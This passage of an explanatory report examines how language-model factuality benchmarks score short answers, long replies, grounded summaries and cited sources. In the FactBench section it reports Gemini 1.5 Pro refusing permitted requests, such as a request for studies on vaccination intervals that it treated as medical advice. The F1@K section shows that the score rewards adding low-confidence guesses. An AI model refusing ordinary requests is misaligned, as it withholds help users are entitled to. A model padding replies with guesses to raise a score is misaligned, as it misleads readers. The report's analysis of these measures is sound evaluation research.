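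How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes the research organisation's own tests with the same questions. When Epoch AI gave models only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI started telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

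Epoch AI reports only accuracy, so its scores now measure almost only recall, plus some lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis gives nearly the opposite instruction, and its scores reflect both what a model knows and how well it recognises what it doesn't know. Most people who ask a chatbot for a fact give neither instruction, so a model may behave differently with them than it does in either test.

### The case for short questions

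Despite these limits, short-answer tests have advantages over checking long responses. The first is that their questions have fairly clear right answers. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of their questions and, after examining the disagreements, estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. They also read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two.

The tests also take little work to grade, because the judge makes one short comparison per question and nobody has to divide a response into claims or find evidence for each. Every model faces the same questions, so a model can't improve its score by writing less or keeping to subjects it knows well, as it can when it chooses what to put in a biography. So far, the results seem hard to distort by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between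 scores on its public and private questions, with an average difference of only 0.2 points.

The answer keys may be less reliable for the hardest questions. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of their remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, mostly because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is well above the earlier estimate of 3%. One likely reason is that they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a wrong answer key makes a question look difficult. After these removals, and with acceptable ranges added for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

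### Why the scores do not carry over to long replies

A test's error rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of details in an ordinary reply. The test uses questions chosen to be hard for models, while in a long reply the model itself chooses most of the claims. Fable's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions therefore shouldn't be taken as the chance that any one claim is false. Doing so would give a reply with thirty claims a 98% chance of containing at least one false claim, assuming errors are independent.

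The difference can be large. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 60.8% of SimpleQA questions, yet evidence supported more than 90% of the claims in the biographies it wrote for Zhao and colleagues. The subjects and perhaps the model versions differed, so the two results can't be compared exactly, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first.

Similarly, a good abstention score doesn't show that a model will leave out facts it doesn't know when it writes a longer response. A model may admit that it doesn't know how many rivets the Eiffel Tower has when asked directly, then give a number in a paragraph about the tower's construction. It has to answer or decline the direct question, but it could leave the number out of the paragraph, and neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience tests whether it does. Accuracy can also change with the format, as it did when the small models in SLAQ answered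 the same questions one at a time and together.

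## How are long answers checked claim by claim?

A short-answer test would give the Eiffel Tower reply full marks without looking at the construction time. To find that error, a checker has to take the reply apart and test every statement in it. Suppose the reply includes this passage, which adds an opinion to four of its ten claims:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the centrepiece of the World's Fair. It took five years to build and contains 2.5 million rivets. It is still the loveliest sight in Paris.

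Long-answer benchmarks typically process such a passage in six steps, most of which a language model carries out:

1. Split the passage into short statements that each make one point.
2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone. "It took five years to build" becomes "The Eiffel Tower took five years to build", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
3. Drop whatever evidence could not settle, such as opinions and advice.
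4. Search Wikipedia, the web or another source for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Have a model judge compare the claim with the evidence.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

| Statement after rewriting | Checkable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 | Yes | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair | Yes | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower took five years to build | Yes | Contradicted: a little over two years |
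| The Eiffel Tower contains 2.5 million rivets | Yes | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower is the loveliest sight in Paris | No | Dropped |

Three of the four checkable claims have support, so claim precision is 75%. If the checker also counted the opinion as an unsupported claim, precision would be 60%.

### FActScore and SAFE

Most of this procedure goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had often judged whole sentences, but sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min and colleagues therefore judged each fact separately. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Software split each biography into facts, one group of annotators corrected the split, and another checked each fact against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.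 A system's score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it agreed to write.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because facts mentioned later are rarer in the training data and because earlier errors lead to more errors. Later experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the first explanation much more than the second.

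The annotators could also label a fact irrelevant, and often did when PerplexityAI copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published figures show that these facts stayed in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85% instead of 71.5%, and ChatGPT about 65% instead of 58.3%. A good part of PerplexityAI's apparent error rate therefore came from irrelevant facts.

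Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact is equally important. They chose biographies as the topic and Wikipedia as the source because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. They also note that a system can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer more often, and they left measuring missing facts to later work.

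In 2024, *Long-form factuality in large language models* extended the approach beyond biographies. It introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE splits a response into individual facts, fills in vague references, and skips facts it rates as irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining fact, a language model sends queries to Google Search over several steps, then labels the fact according to whether the results support it. SAFE costs less than a twentieth as much as human checking. The researchers tested thirteen models from four families and found that larger ones were generally more factual. They also added a metric, F1@K, that accounts for how much a response covers.

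### Claims that nobody can settle

Explanations and advice contain much more than facts about the world. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from SAFE, a checker that extracts everything. SAFE listed "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" as claims. It also split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The first claim counts as true if the building exists, even though no reader needed it.

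VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. The extraction model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. The number of claims extracted depends strongly on the kind of text. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.31 checkable claims per sentence, while its short stories contained 0.03.

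Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the odd claims. They also asked the annotators to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

Even a checkable claim can remain undecided after a search. For example, one response mentioned a 2019 systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine, without saying which review it meant. When the annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they judged that the results supported 55%, contradicted nine claims (under 3%), and were inconclusive for the other 42%, including seven claims with conflicting evidence. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the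 inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts undecided statements separately. Its checker, VERIFY, first labels each part of a response by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer, and checks only facts and claims. A "fact" here is an objective statement, such as one giving a graphics card's memory bandwidth, while a "claim" depends on context, such as one calling the difference in bandwidth between two cards "relatively small". VERIFY then searches Google in up to five rounds, revising its query after reading the results, and labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable.

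Other checkers handle missing evidence differently. When a search finds nothing, Factcheck-GPT uses the model judge's own knowledge, which raises scores but makes the verdict depend on the kind of memory the benchmark is supposed to test. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) calculates a probability that each claim is true, starting at 50% and moving up or down with the evidence. A claim with no relevant evidence stays at 50% and is labeled "unverified".

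### What FactBench found

FactBench itself is a set of 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, including travel plans, medical questions and recommendations for graphics cards. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took them from a million real conversations between users and chatbots. After removing prompts that were unclear or that had no checkable answer, they kept the ones whose original responses had the most errors according to this score:

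hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(checkable statements)

Dividing the number of false claims by the square root of the total number of claims keeps the many true statements in a long response from obscuring its errors. Two false claims out of ten give a score of 0.63, and twelve out of sixty give 1.55, although 20% of the claims are false in both cases.

The researchers then gave the prompts to newer models and measured the precision of the responses. These are the percentages of checkable statements that VERIFY marked as supported:

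| Model | Hard prompts | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 80.7 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.8 | 78.0 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.6 | 75.1 | 86.6 |

All four models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems people use today. They also understate how accurate the models were in everyday use in 2024, because the benchmark consists of prompts that chatbots had already struggled with. The drop from easy to hard prompts partly results from how the benchmark defines difficulty. A prompt counts as hard if the chatbot that originally struggled with it was one of the strongest in the data, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2.

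The larger Llama model had almost six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its precision was slightly lower in all three groups. Yet a smaller share of its statements were unsupported. Its precision was lower because it used more subjective adjectives, such as "solid" and "well-known", which VERIFY tends to mark as undecidable. Someone who saw only the precision figures could easily conclude that the larger model got more facts wrong.

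Gemini 1.5 Pro declined nearly 10% of the hard prompts, far more than the other models. The researchers judged a quarter of its refusals unjustified. For example, it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccinations as a request for medical advice. Such refusals don't affect precision, because a response with no claims has nothing to check. In 2025, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published the final version of the benchmark, which covers models from six families, and reported the same three findings.

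### How F1@K rewards length

Since a bare "1889" has perfect precision, F1@K combines precision with a form of recall. Let *n* be the number of claims in a response, *S* the number that have support, and *K* the number of supported claims that would count as a complete response. In the notation that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use, somewhat simplified:

precision = S ÷ n

recall up to K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

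F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If no claim has support, the score is zero. VeriScore calculates F1@K for each response and then takes the average.

Eight of the ten claims in the Eiffel Tower reply are true, so its precision is 0.8. If K is 64, its recall is 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125 and its F1@64 is 0.2 ÷ 0.925, or about 0.22. A longer reply with 48 true claims out of 60 has the same precision, but its recall is 48 ÷ 64 = 0.75 and its F1@64 is 1.2 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.77. The longer reply scores more than three times as high, although it makes twelve false statements instead of two. The FactBench hallucination score would rank the two replies in the opposite order.

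Removing the errors from the short reply hardly raises its score, which is 0.27 when all ten claims are true. A sixty-claim reply with seventeen true claims and forty-three false ones also scores 0.27, and its unrounded score is very slightly higher.

The result depends heavily on K:

| K | Ten claims, eight true | Ten claims, all true | Sixty claims, forty-eight true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
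| 16 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

At K = 8, the two replies with 80% precision score the same, and the error-free reply scores higher than both. By K = 16, the long reply scores higher than the error-free one. A high K is reasonable for a request for a detailed history of the tower, but not for a question about when it opened.

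The formula also shows when another claim is worth adding. As long as S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S ÷ (n + K). Adding a claim that has probability *q* of being true changes the expected score to 2(S + q) ÷ (n + K + 1), which is an improvement whenever

q > S ÷ (n + K)

The right-hand side is half the current score. For the Eiffel Tower reply at K = 64, this threshold is 8 ÷ 74, or 11%, so a guess with a 15% chance of being right would raise the expected score. This matters if a developer uses the score to train a model. For the sixty-claim reply, the threshold is 39%. Once a response has K supported claims, its recall can't increase, so additional claims help only if they raise precision.

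Researchers choose K in different ways. *Long-form factuality in large language models* describes it as the length a user prefers. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per response, across all models, for a given type of prompt. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, instead takes the median number of supported claims, which is lower if some claims lack support.

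With either median, a response's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. If adding models that give longer answers raised K from 16 to 32, the score for the same Eiffel Tower reply would fall from 0.62 to 0.38. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) make a similar objection. The number of facts a good response needs depends on the question and how much detail the user wants, and neither can be inferred from how a group of models usually answers.

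### When every claim counts the same

F1@K and FActScore both count every claim equally, whatever it is about. A reply with nine true statements about a drug's history and one wrong dose has a precision of 90%, the same as a biography with nine true statements and one wrong birthplace. Trivial claims also count in full, so adding ten statements like "Paris is a city" to the Eiffel Tower reply would raise its F1@64 from 0.22 to 0.43.

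*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to the question of which ethnic minority in China is the largest. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as over 18 million, when the reference figure is over 19 million. The other wrongly names the Han, who are the majority. Each reply has one false claim out of four, so both have a precision of 75%, though only the first answers the question correctly.

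Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much difference such an error makes. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then had it make two altered copies of every answer. One copy leaves out the most important piece of information and the other gets it wrong. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, "Apache" becomes "Sioux". GPT-4o also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not it was true. These are the results for questions with a single right answer, where an "expected fact" is one that GPT-4o had drawn from reference documents:

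| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Expected facts present, all | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Expected facts present, vital only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, and it didn't fall at all when the answer was missing. The size of the drops depends mostly on how many claims are counted. A response had about 22 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points. Only about four of those claims were vital, so if only vital claims count, one error lowers the score by roughly 23 points, close to the 24-point drop that Wanner and colleagues observed.

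Flagging every answer that has an unsupported vital claim best separates the altered answers from the originals, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of those may contain real errors, and for others the reference documents may not cover the claim. The approach also works much worse for open-ended requests. When the prompt asked for a biography or general information, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and falsifying the key fact lowered vital precision by seven points and FActScore by five. Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace.

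Ning and colleagues also weight claims by importance, in a benchmark of 2,746 Chinese questions. Their weighted scores correlated with human judgments at 0.70 (p = 0.036). They may have calculated this correlation across the nine models they tested, since nine data points would give about that p-value. If so, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

### Weighting claims by the harm they could do

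In medicine, the more natural weight is what would happen if someone acted on the claim. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, apply this to answers for veterinarians. A model judge rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient) without considering whether it is true. Separately, the judge decides whether the excerpts cited in the answer support the claim, so the test measures faithfulness to those excerpts and not factuality. With *w* as the harm rating:

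score = total of w^2.426 for supported claims ÷ total of w^2.426 for all claims

The researchers chose the exponent so that, in an answer with one claim at each level, the claim rated 5 carries half the total weight. If the excerpts support every claim except that one, such as a drug dose, the answer scores 50%. If the only unsupported claim is the year of a study, rated 1, the answer scores 99%. With equal weights, both answers would score 80%.

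To test the method, veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from the answers of six models. They agreed only moderately on harm, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their alpha was 0.62 on whether the excerpts supported a claim. The best model judges' ratings correlated with the combined expert ratings at 0.80 for support and 0.76 for harm.

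The weights had little effect on how closely the final score matched the experts' weighted score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation across passages was 0.78 with the judge's harm ratings and 0.79 without them. This is probably in part because the passages contained only about four claims on average, and the weights cancel out when the excerpts support all of the claims or none. The ratings did improve estimates of the total unsupported risk in a passage, raising the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. They also reduced false alarms when the researchers looked for passages with an unsupported high-risk claim. A warning about such a claim is probably more useful than a percentage to a vet deciding what to double-check.

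*First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses a similar idea for medical advice to doctors, but scores recommended actions instead of factual claims. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. An answer loses points for suggesting something dangerous and for failing to mention a necessary treatment. The researchers chose the weights that gave the most stable ranking of models, which is sensible for a leaderboard but doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

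### Measuring what a reply leaves out

The recall in F1@K depends only on how many true claims a response contains. A reply about the Eiffel Tower could reach K with facts about rivets and paint and never say when the tower opened. To detect this omission, a checker needs a list of the facts that a good answer should include.

Jafari and colleagues build such a list automatically. They retrieve documents for the question, have a language model extract facts from them, and merge duplicates. A model judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With both ratings counting equally:

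importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all facts on the list

Suppose the list for the Eiffel Tower question has three facts. The opening year gets ratings of 5 and 5, which give it an importance of 2. The day the public was first admitted gets 5 and 4, for an importance of 1.75, and the number of rivets gets 2 and 2, for 0.5. The reply gives the year and the number of rivets but not the day. Its unweighted recall is two out of three, or 67%, and its weighted recall is 2.5 ÷ 4.25, or 59%.

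Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three sets of prompts. The highest unweighted recall was 10.9% for biographies, 44.4% for a sample of LongFact, and 8.5% for LongForm, a set of varied writing tasks. The models were better at including the most important fact than at covering the whole list. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, and that incompleteness is a major weakness.

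The figures support this only in part. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The low recall for biographies may also be due as much to the lists as to the models. Gemini made roughly 35 claims about each person but covered only about one in nine of the listed facts. The model that builds the list is instructed to choose facts that offer "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements, so the list may well leave out much of what an ordinary biography contains.

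The precision figures have a similar problem. In Jafari and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 13.3% on biographies of the same 183 people that *FActScore* uses, whereas Zhao and colleagues found support for more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies. GPT-4o mini is a weaker model, but that can't explain most of the gap. The most common verdict in Jafari and colleagues' test was "not supported", and contradictions were much rarer, so the judge probably had too little evidence for most claims.

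Wanner and colleagues had the same difficulty. Even their unaltered answers to single-answer questions contained only 52% of the vital facts on the list. They point out that a response can score well on recall only if it happens to match the documents the list was drawn from, which is unlikely when much has been written about the subject. Recall is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an answer against the same list than for measuring completeness in absolute terms.

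*VeriFact* (2025) makes such comparisons easier to repeat because its benchmark, FactRBench, supplies reference facts for each prompt along with the full web pages behind them. Checking the recall measures themselves is harder. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that existing recall benchmarks have no responses whose degree of completeness is known, so its own tests had to rely on approximate labels. These labels show whether a score is plausible but not whether it is exact.

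## Do supplied documents or web search prevent false details?

Supplying a document should reduce false details, since the model no longer has to recall the facts. Web search offers similar help, but the model must first find the right pages. A supplied document can also make a long answer easier to check. Finding evidence is often the hardest part of checking, because a checker may reject a true claim for lack of a source. A benchmark can avoid this problem by comparing the reply with the supplied document alone.

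### Summaries of a supplied article

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a widely used leaderboard of this kind. In late 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, on subjects including law, medicine and finance, because the leading models' scores had become very similar.

The model receives an article of up to 32,000 tokens and has to summarise it in no more than a fifth of its length. The instructions tell it to use only the article, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. A detector called HHEM, which makes some mistakes of its own, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

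hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ summaries written

The result is a kind of response error rate, since the detector scores each summary as a whole.

The test measures faithfulness to the supplied text, so it can pass false statements and fail true ones. Suppose an article correctly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, wrongly says that it took five years to build, and doesn't mention its material or its height record.

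| Statement in the summary | In the article? | True? | Error under the test's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | Yes | Yes | No |
| It took five years to build | Yes | No | No |
| It is made of wrought iron | No | Yes | Yes |
| It held the height record until 1935 | No | No | Yes |

A model could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero and still repeat every mistake in the articles. The wrought iron detail is different because it told the reader of that summary something true. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that tests like this depend heavily on whether a model can follow an instruction to use only the supplied document, so they may not measure hallucination cleanly.

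The relaunch results fit that concern, though they don't prove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara does not explain the pattern. Stronger models may add more background and draw more conclusions, both of which the instructions forbid. They may also write longer summaries, which leaves more room for unsupported claims. For most models, rates were higher on longer articles and on difficult ones, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up.

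Refusals make hallucination rates harder to compare because the rate counts only the summaries a model writes. Suppose the detector flags 100 of a model's 1,000 summaries, for a rate of 10%. If the model had declined to summarise 50 of those 100 articles, its rate would have been 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3%. Vectara publishes an answer rate next to each hallucination rate for this reason. Its chart of the best models left out any that answered less than 95% of the time, a cutoff the model in this example would just meet.

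### Replies that must also address the request

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding does count an unhelpful reply as a failure. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document (2,500 tokens on average), a request that calls for a long reply, and an instruction to rely only on the document. In one prompt, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and how they might affect the people who do the job now.

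A model judge fails a whole response if it contains one piece of information that the prompt doesn't support, though greetings and opinions need no support. Jacovi and colleagues bar outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document, so a model that corrects a mistake in the document should fail, even though most readers would probably find that correction the most useful sentence in the reply.

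Under these rules alone, a vague reply would be safest. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The annual report supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain the fall. Judges therefore also decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as inaccurate.

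In the original version, a response failed this second check only if all three judges failed it, which removed just the worst cases. Scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The check doesn't measure completeness, so a summary that leaves out half of the important findings could still pass if it makes a reasonable attempt at the request.

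When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led nine models with 83.6%. A year later, the top score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts were the same but the judges were newer, so the drop doesn't show that models got worse at using documents.

If responses contain 20 claims each and errors are independent, a pass rate of around 70% means that only about 1.8% of the claims lack support, though the pass rate may sound low for models that are given the facts.

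### What the FACTS average combines

In December 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform that hosts data science competitions and benchmarks, made FACTS Grounding one part of a suite of four. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, define the overall FACTS Score as the plain average of the four parts. These were some of the launch results, in percent:

| Part | What the model can use | What a response needs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o3 |
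|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A supplied document | Support for every claim, and a real attempt at the request | 69.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| Multimodal | An image and its own knowledge | Most of the essential facts and no contradictions | 46.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| Parametric | Its own knowledge only | The target answer | 76.4 | 55.8 | 30.6 | 57.1 |
| Search | A web search tool | The target answer | 83.8 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
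| FACTS Score | | | 68.8 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, but the table still shows that similar averages can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.5 because it answered more questions correctly from memory. Claude would have been a much better choice for summarising a report, since it produced acceptable replies from documents 62% of the time, against 36% for o3.

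The parts also differ in how they score false details. Parametric, the closed-book part, has 2,104 questions based on what users search for, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The search part has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as adding up the birth years of three Olympic boxers, and all models use the same search engine, Brave. Both parts grade only the target answer, much as SimpleQA does, so errors in the surrounding details don't affect half of the FACTS Score.

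The image part penalises false details. For each of about 1,500 questions, human annotators made one list of facts that a good answer must include and another of facts that are relevant but not required. A response fails if it contradicts either list, the image or common knowledge. One prompt asks for a description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen. The model's response covered all four essential facts and failed only because it described the artist's name as white text in a corner of the mural. The name is in black text below the mural.

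Cheng and colleagues report the two checks separately, so their results allow a rough estimate of how often a sufficient answer contains a false detail. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its responses but passed both checks in only 46.1%. So 22.3% of its responses covered the essential facts but also contained a contradiction, which is about a third of the responses that covered those facts. The same calculation gives about a quarter for GPT-5 and more than half for Grok 4.

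The true shares may be somewhat lower, because human annotations confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the judge flagged, though it also missed about a fifth of the real ones. The errors also include misreadings of the image, which can't occur in a text-only reply.

In the search part, a model with higher accuracy can still give more wrong answers, because models decline to answer at different rates. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and declined 4.4%, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly but declined 16.9%, and it gave about 10 wrong answers per 100.

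Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the suite and that a Google model came first, but also notes safeguards, including a private set of questions.

The way the researchers built and graded the test could have helped or hurt Google's models. In the closed-book part, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key using search and later graded the responses, but three human annotators checked each answer, and a panel of judges from three companies gave the same ranking of models. In the search part, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and they built two of the four groups from questions that Gemini models had failed even with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models in that part.

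### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

When a user supplies a document, it is at least clear which source the reply has to match. When a model searches the web instead, it may cite a source that doesn't exist as described, or a real one that doesn't say what the model claims. A user can check for the first problem by clicking the link, but has to read the source to find the second.

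HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, measures the two separately. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source next to each factual claim. For the published results, Fan and colleagues used all 200 coding questions and a sample of 100 from each other subject, and checked five claims per response.

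A model judge looks up each cited source and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs. In one of the failures it found, a model's response included a correct citation to the SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the questions must have answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error.

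A reference fails if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year, so a failed reference may still point to a real source. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it. Coding answers seldom have citations, so the judge checks them for packages or functions that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole response.

These are the error rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. Both versions of GPT-5.2 reason before answering.

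| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 in law or for Claude in coding, where the small increases could be due to chance. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the best average as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, but that average combines two different measures, the share of claims with a failed citation for three subjects and the share of responses with an error for coding.

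The high rates without search also need careful interpretation, because those models had to cite their sources from memory, which few users ask for. If a model learned a true fact from one paper but attributed it to another, HalluHard would count that as a hallucination. Claude's 84% is the share of research claims that failed at least one of the two checks, and it includes an unknown number of true claims.

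On the research questions, search reduced Claude's reference errors by about four-fifths, from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell by about two-thirds, from 83.9% to 29.5%. The gap between these proportional reductions was much wider for GPT-5.2, whose reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4% while its unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

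These figures overlap, because a claim with a bad reference usually fails the content check too. Subtracting the reference errors from the total error rate shows how many claims had a correct reference that didn't support them:

| Research claims, in percent | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
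| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Correct reference, supported claim | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

Search halved the middle group for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Even with search, when the models gave a correct reference, the source did not support the claim about half of the time for GPT-5.2 and about a quarter of the time for Claude. A correct reference is therefore weak evidence that the claim next to it is accurate, at least for these two models and questions this specialised.

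Part of the reason may be that the models could not open PDFs from their search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have had only an abstract or a short extract to work from, while the judge could read the full text and find that a detail was missing. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower error rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that were easier to read. An encyclopedia article might be less useful to a user who needs the original research, even when it fully supports the claim.

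Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half from papers with more than 1,000. Questions about better-known subjects would probably produce fewer errors, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary searches.

### Errors that carry over between turns

In law, research and medicine, error rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references in the first answer to a research question that appeared again later, which ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

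This shows that some errors persist, and a user who asks a follow-up question may take a repeated false citation as confirmation. But the counts are small. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 wrong references. If each repeated reference supported one of the roughly 1,000 claims that the judge checked in later turns, the repeats would add only about one percentage point to the error rate. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which repeated 34 references, they would add about three.

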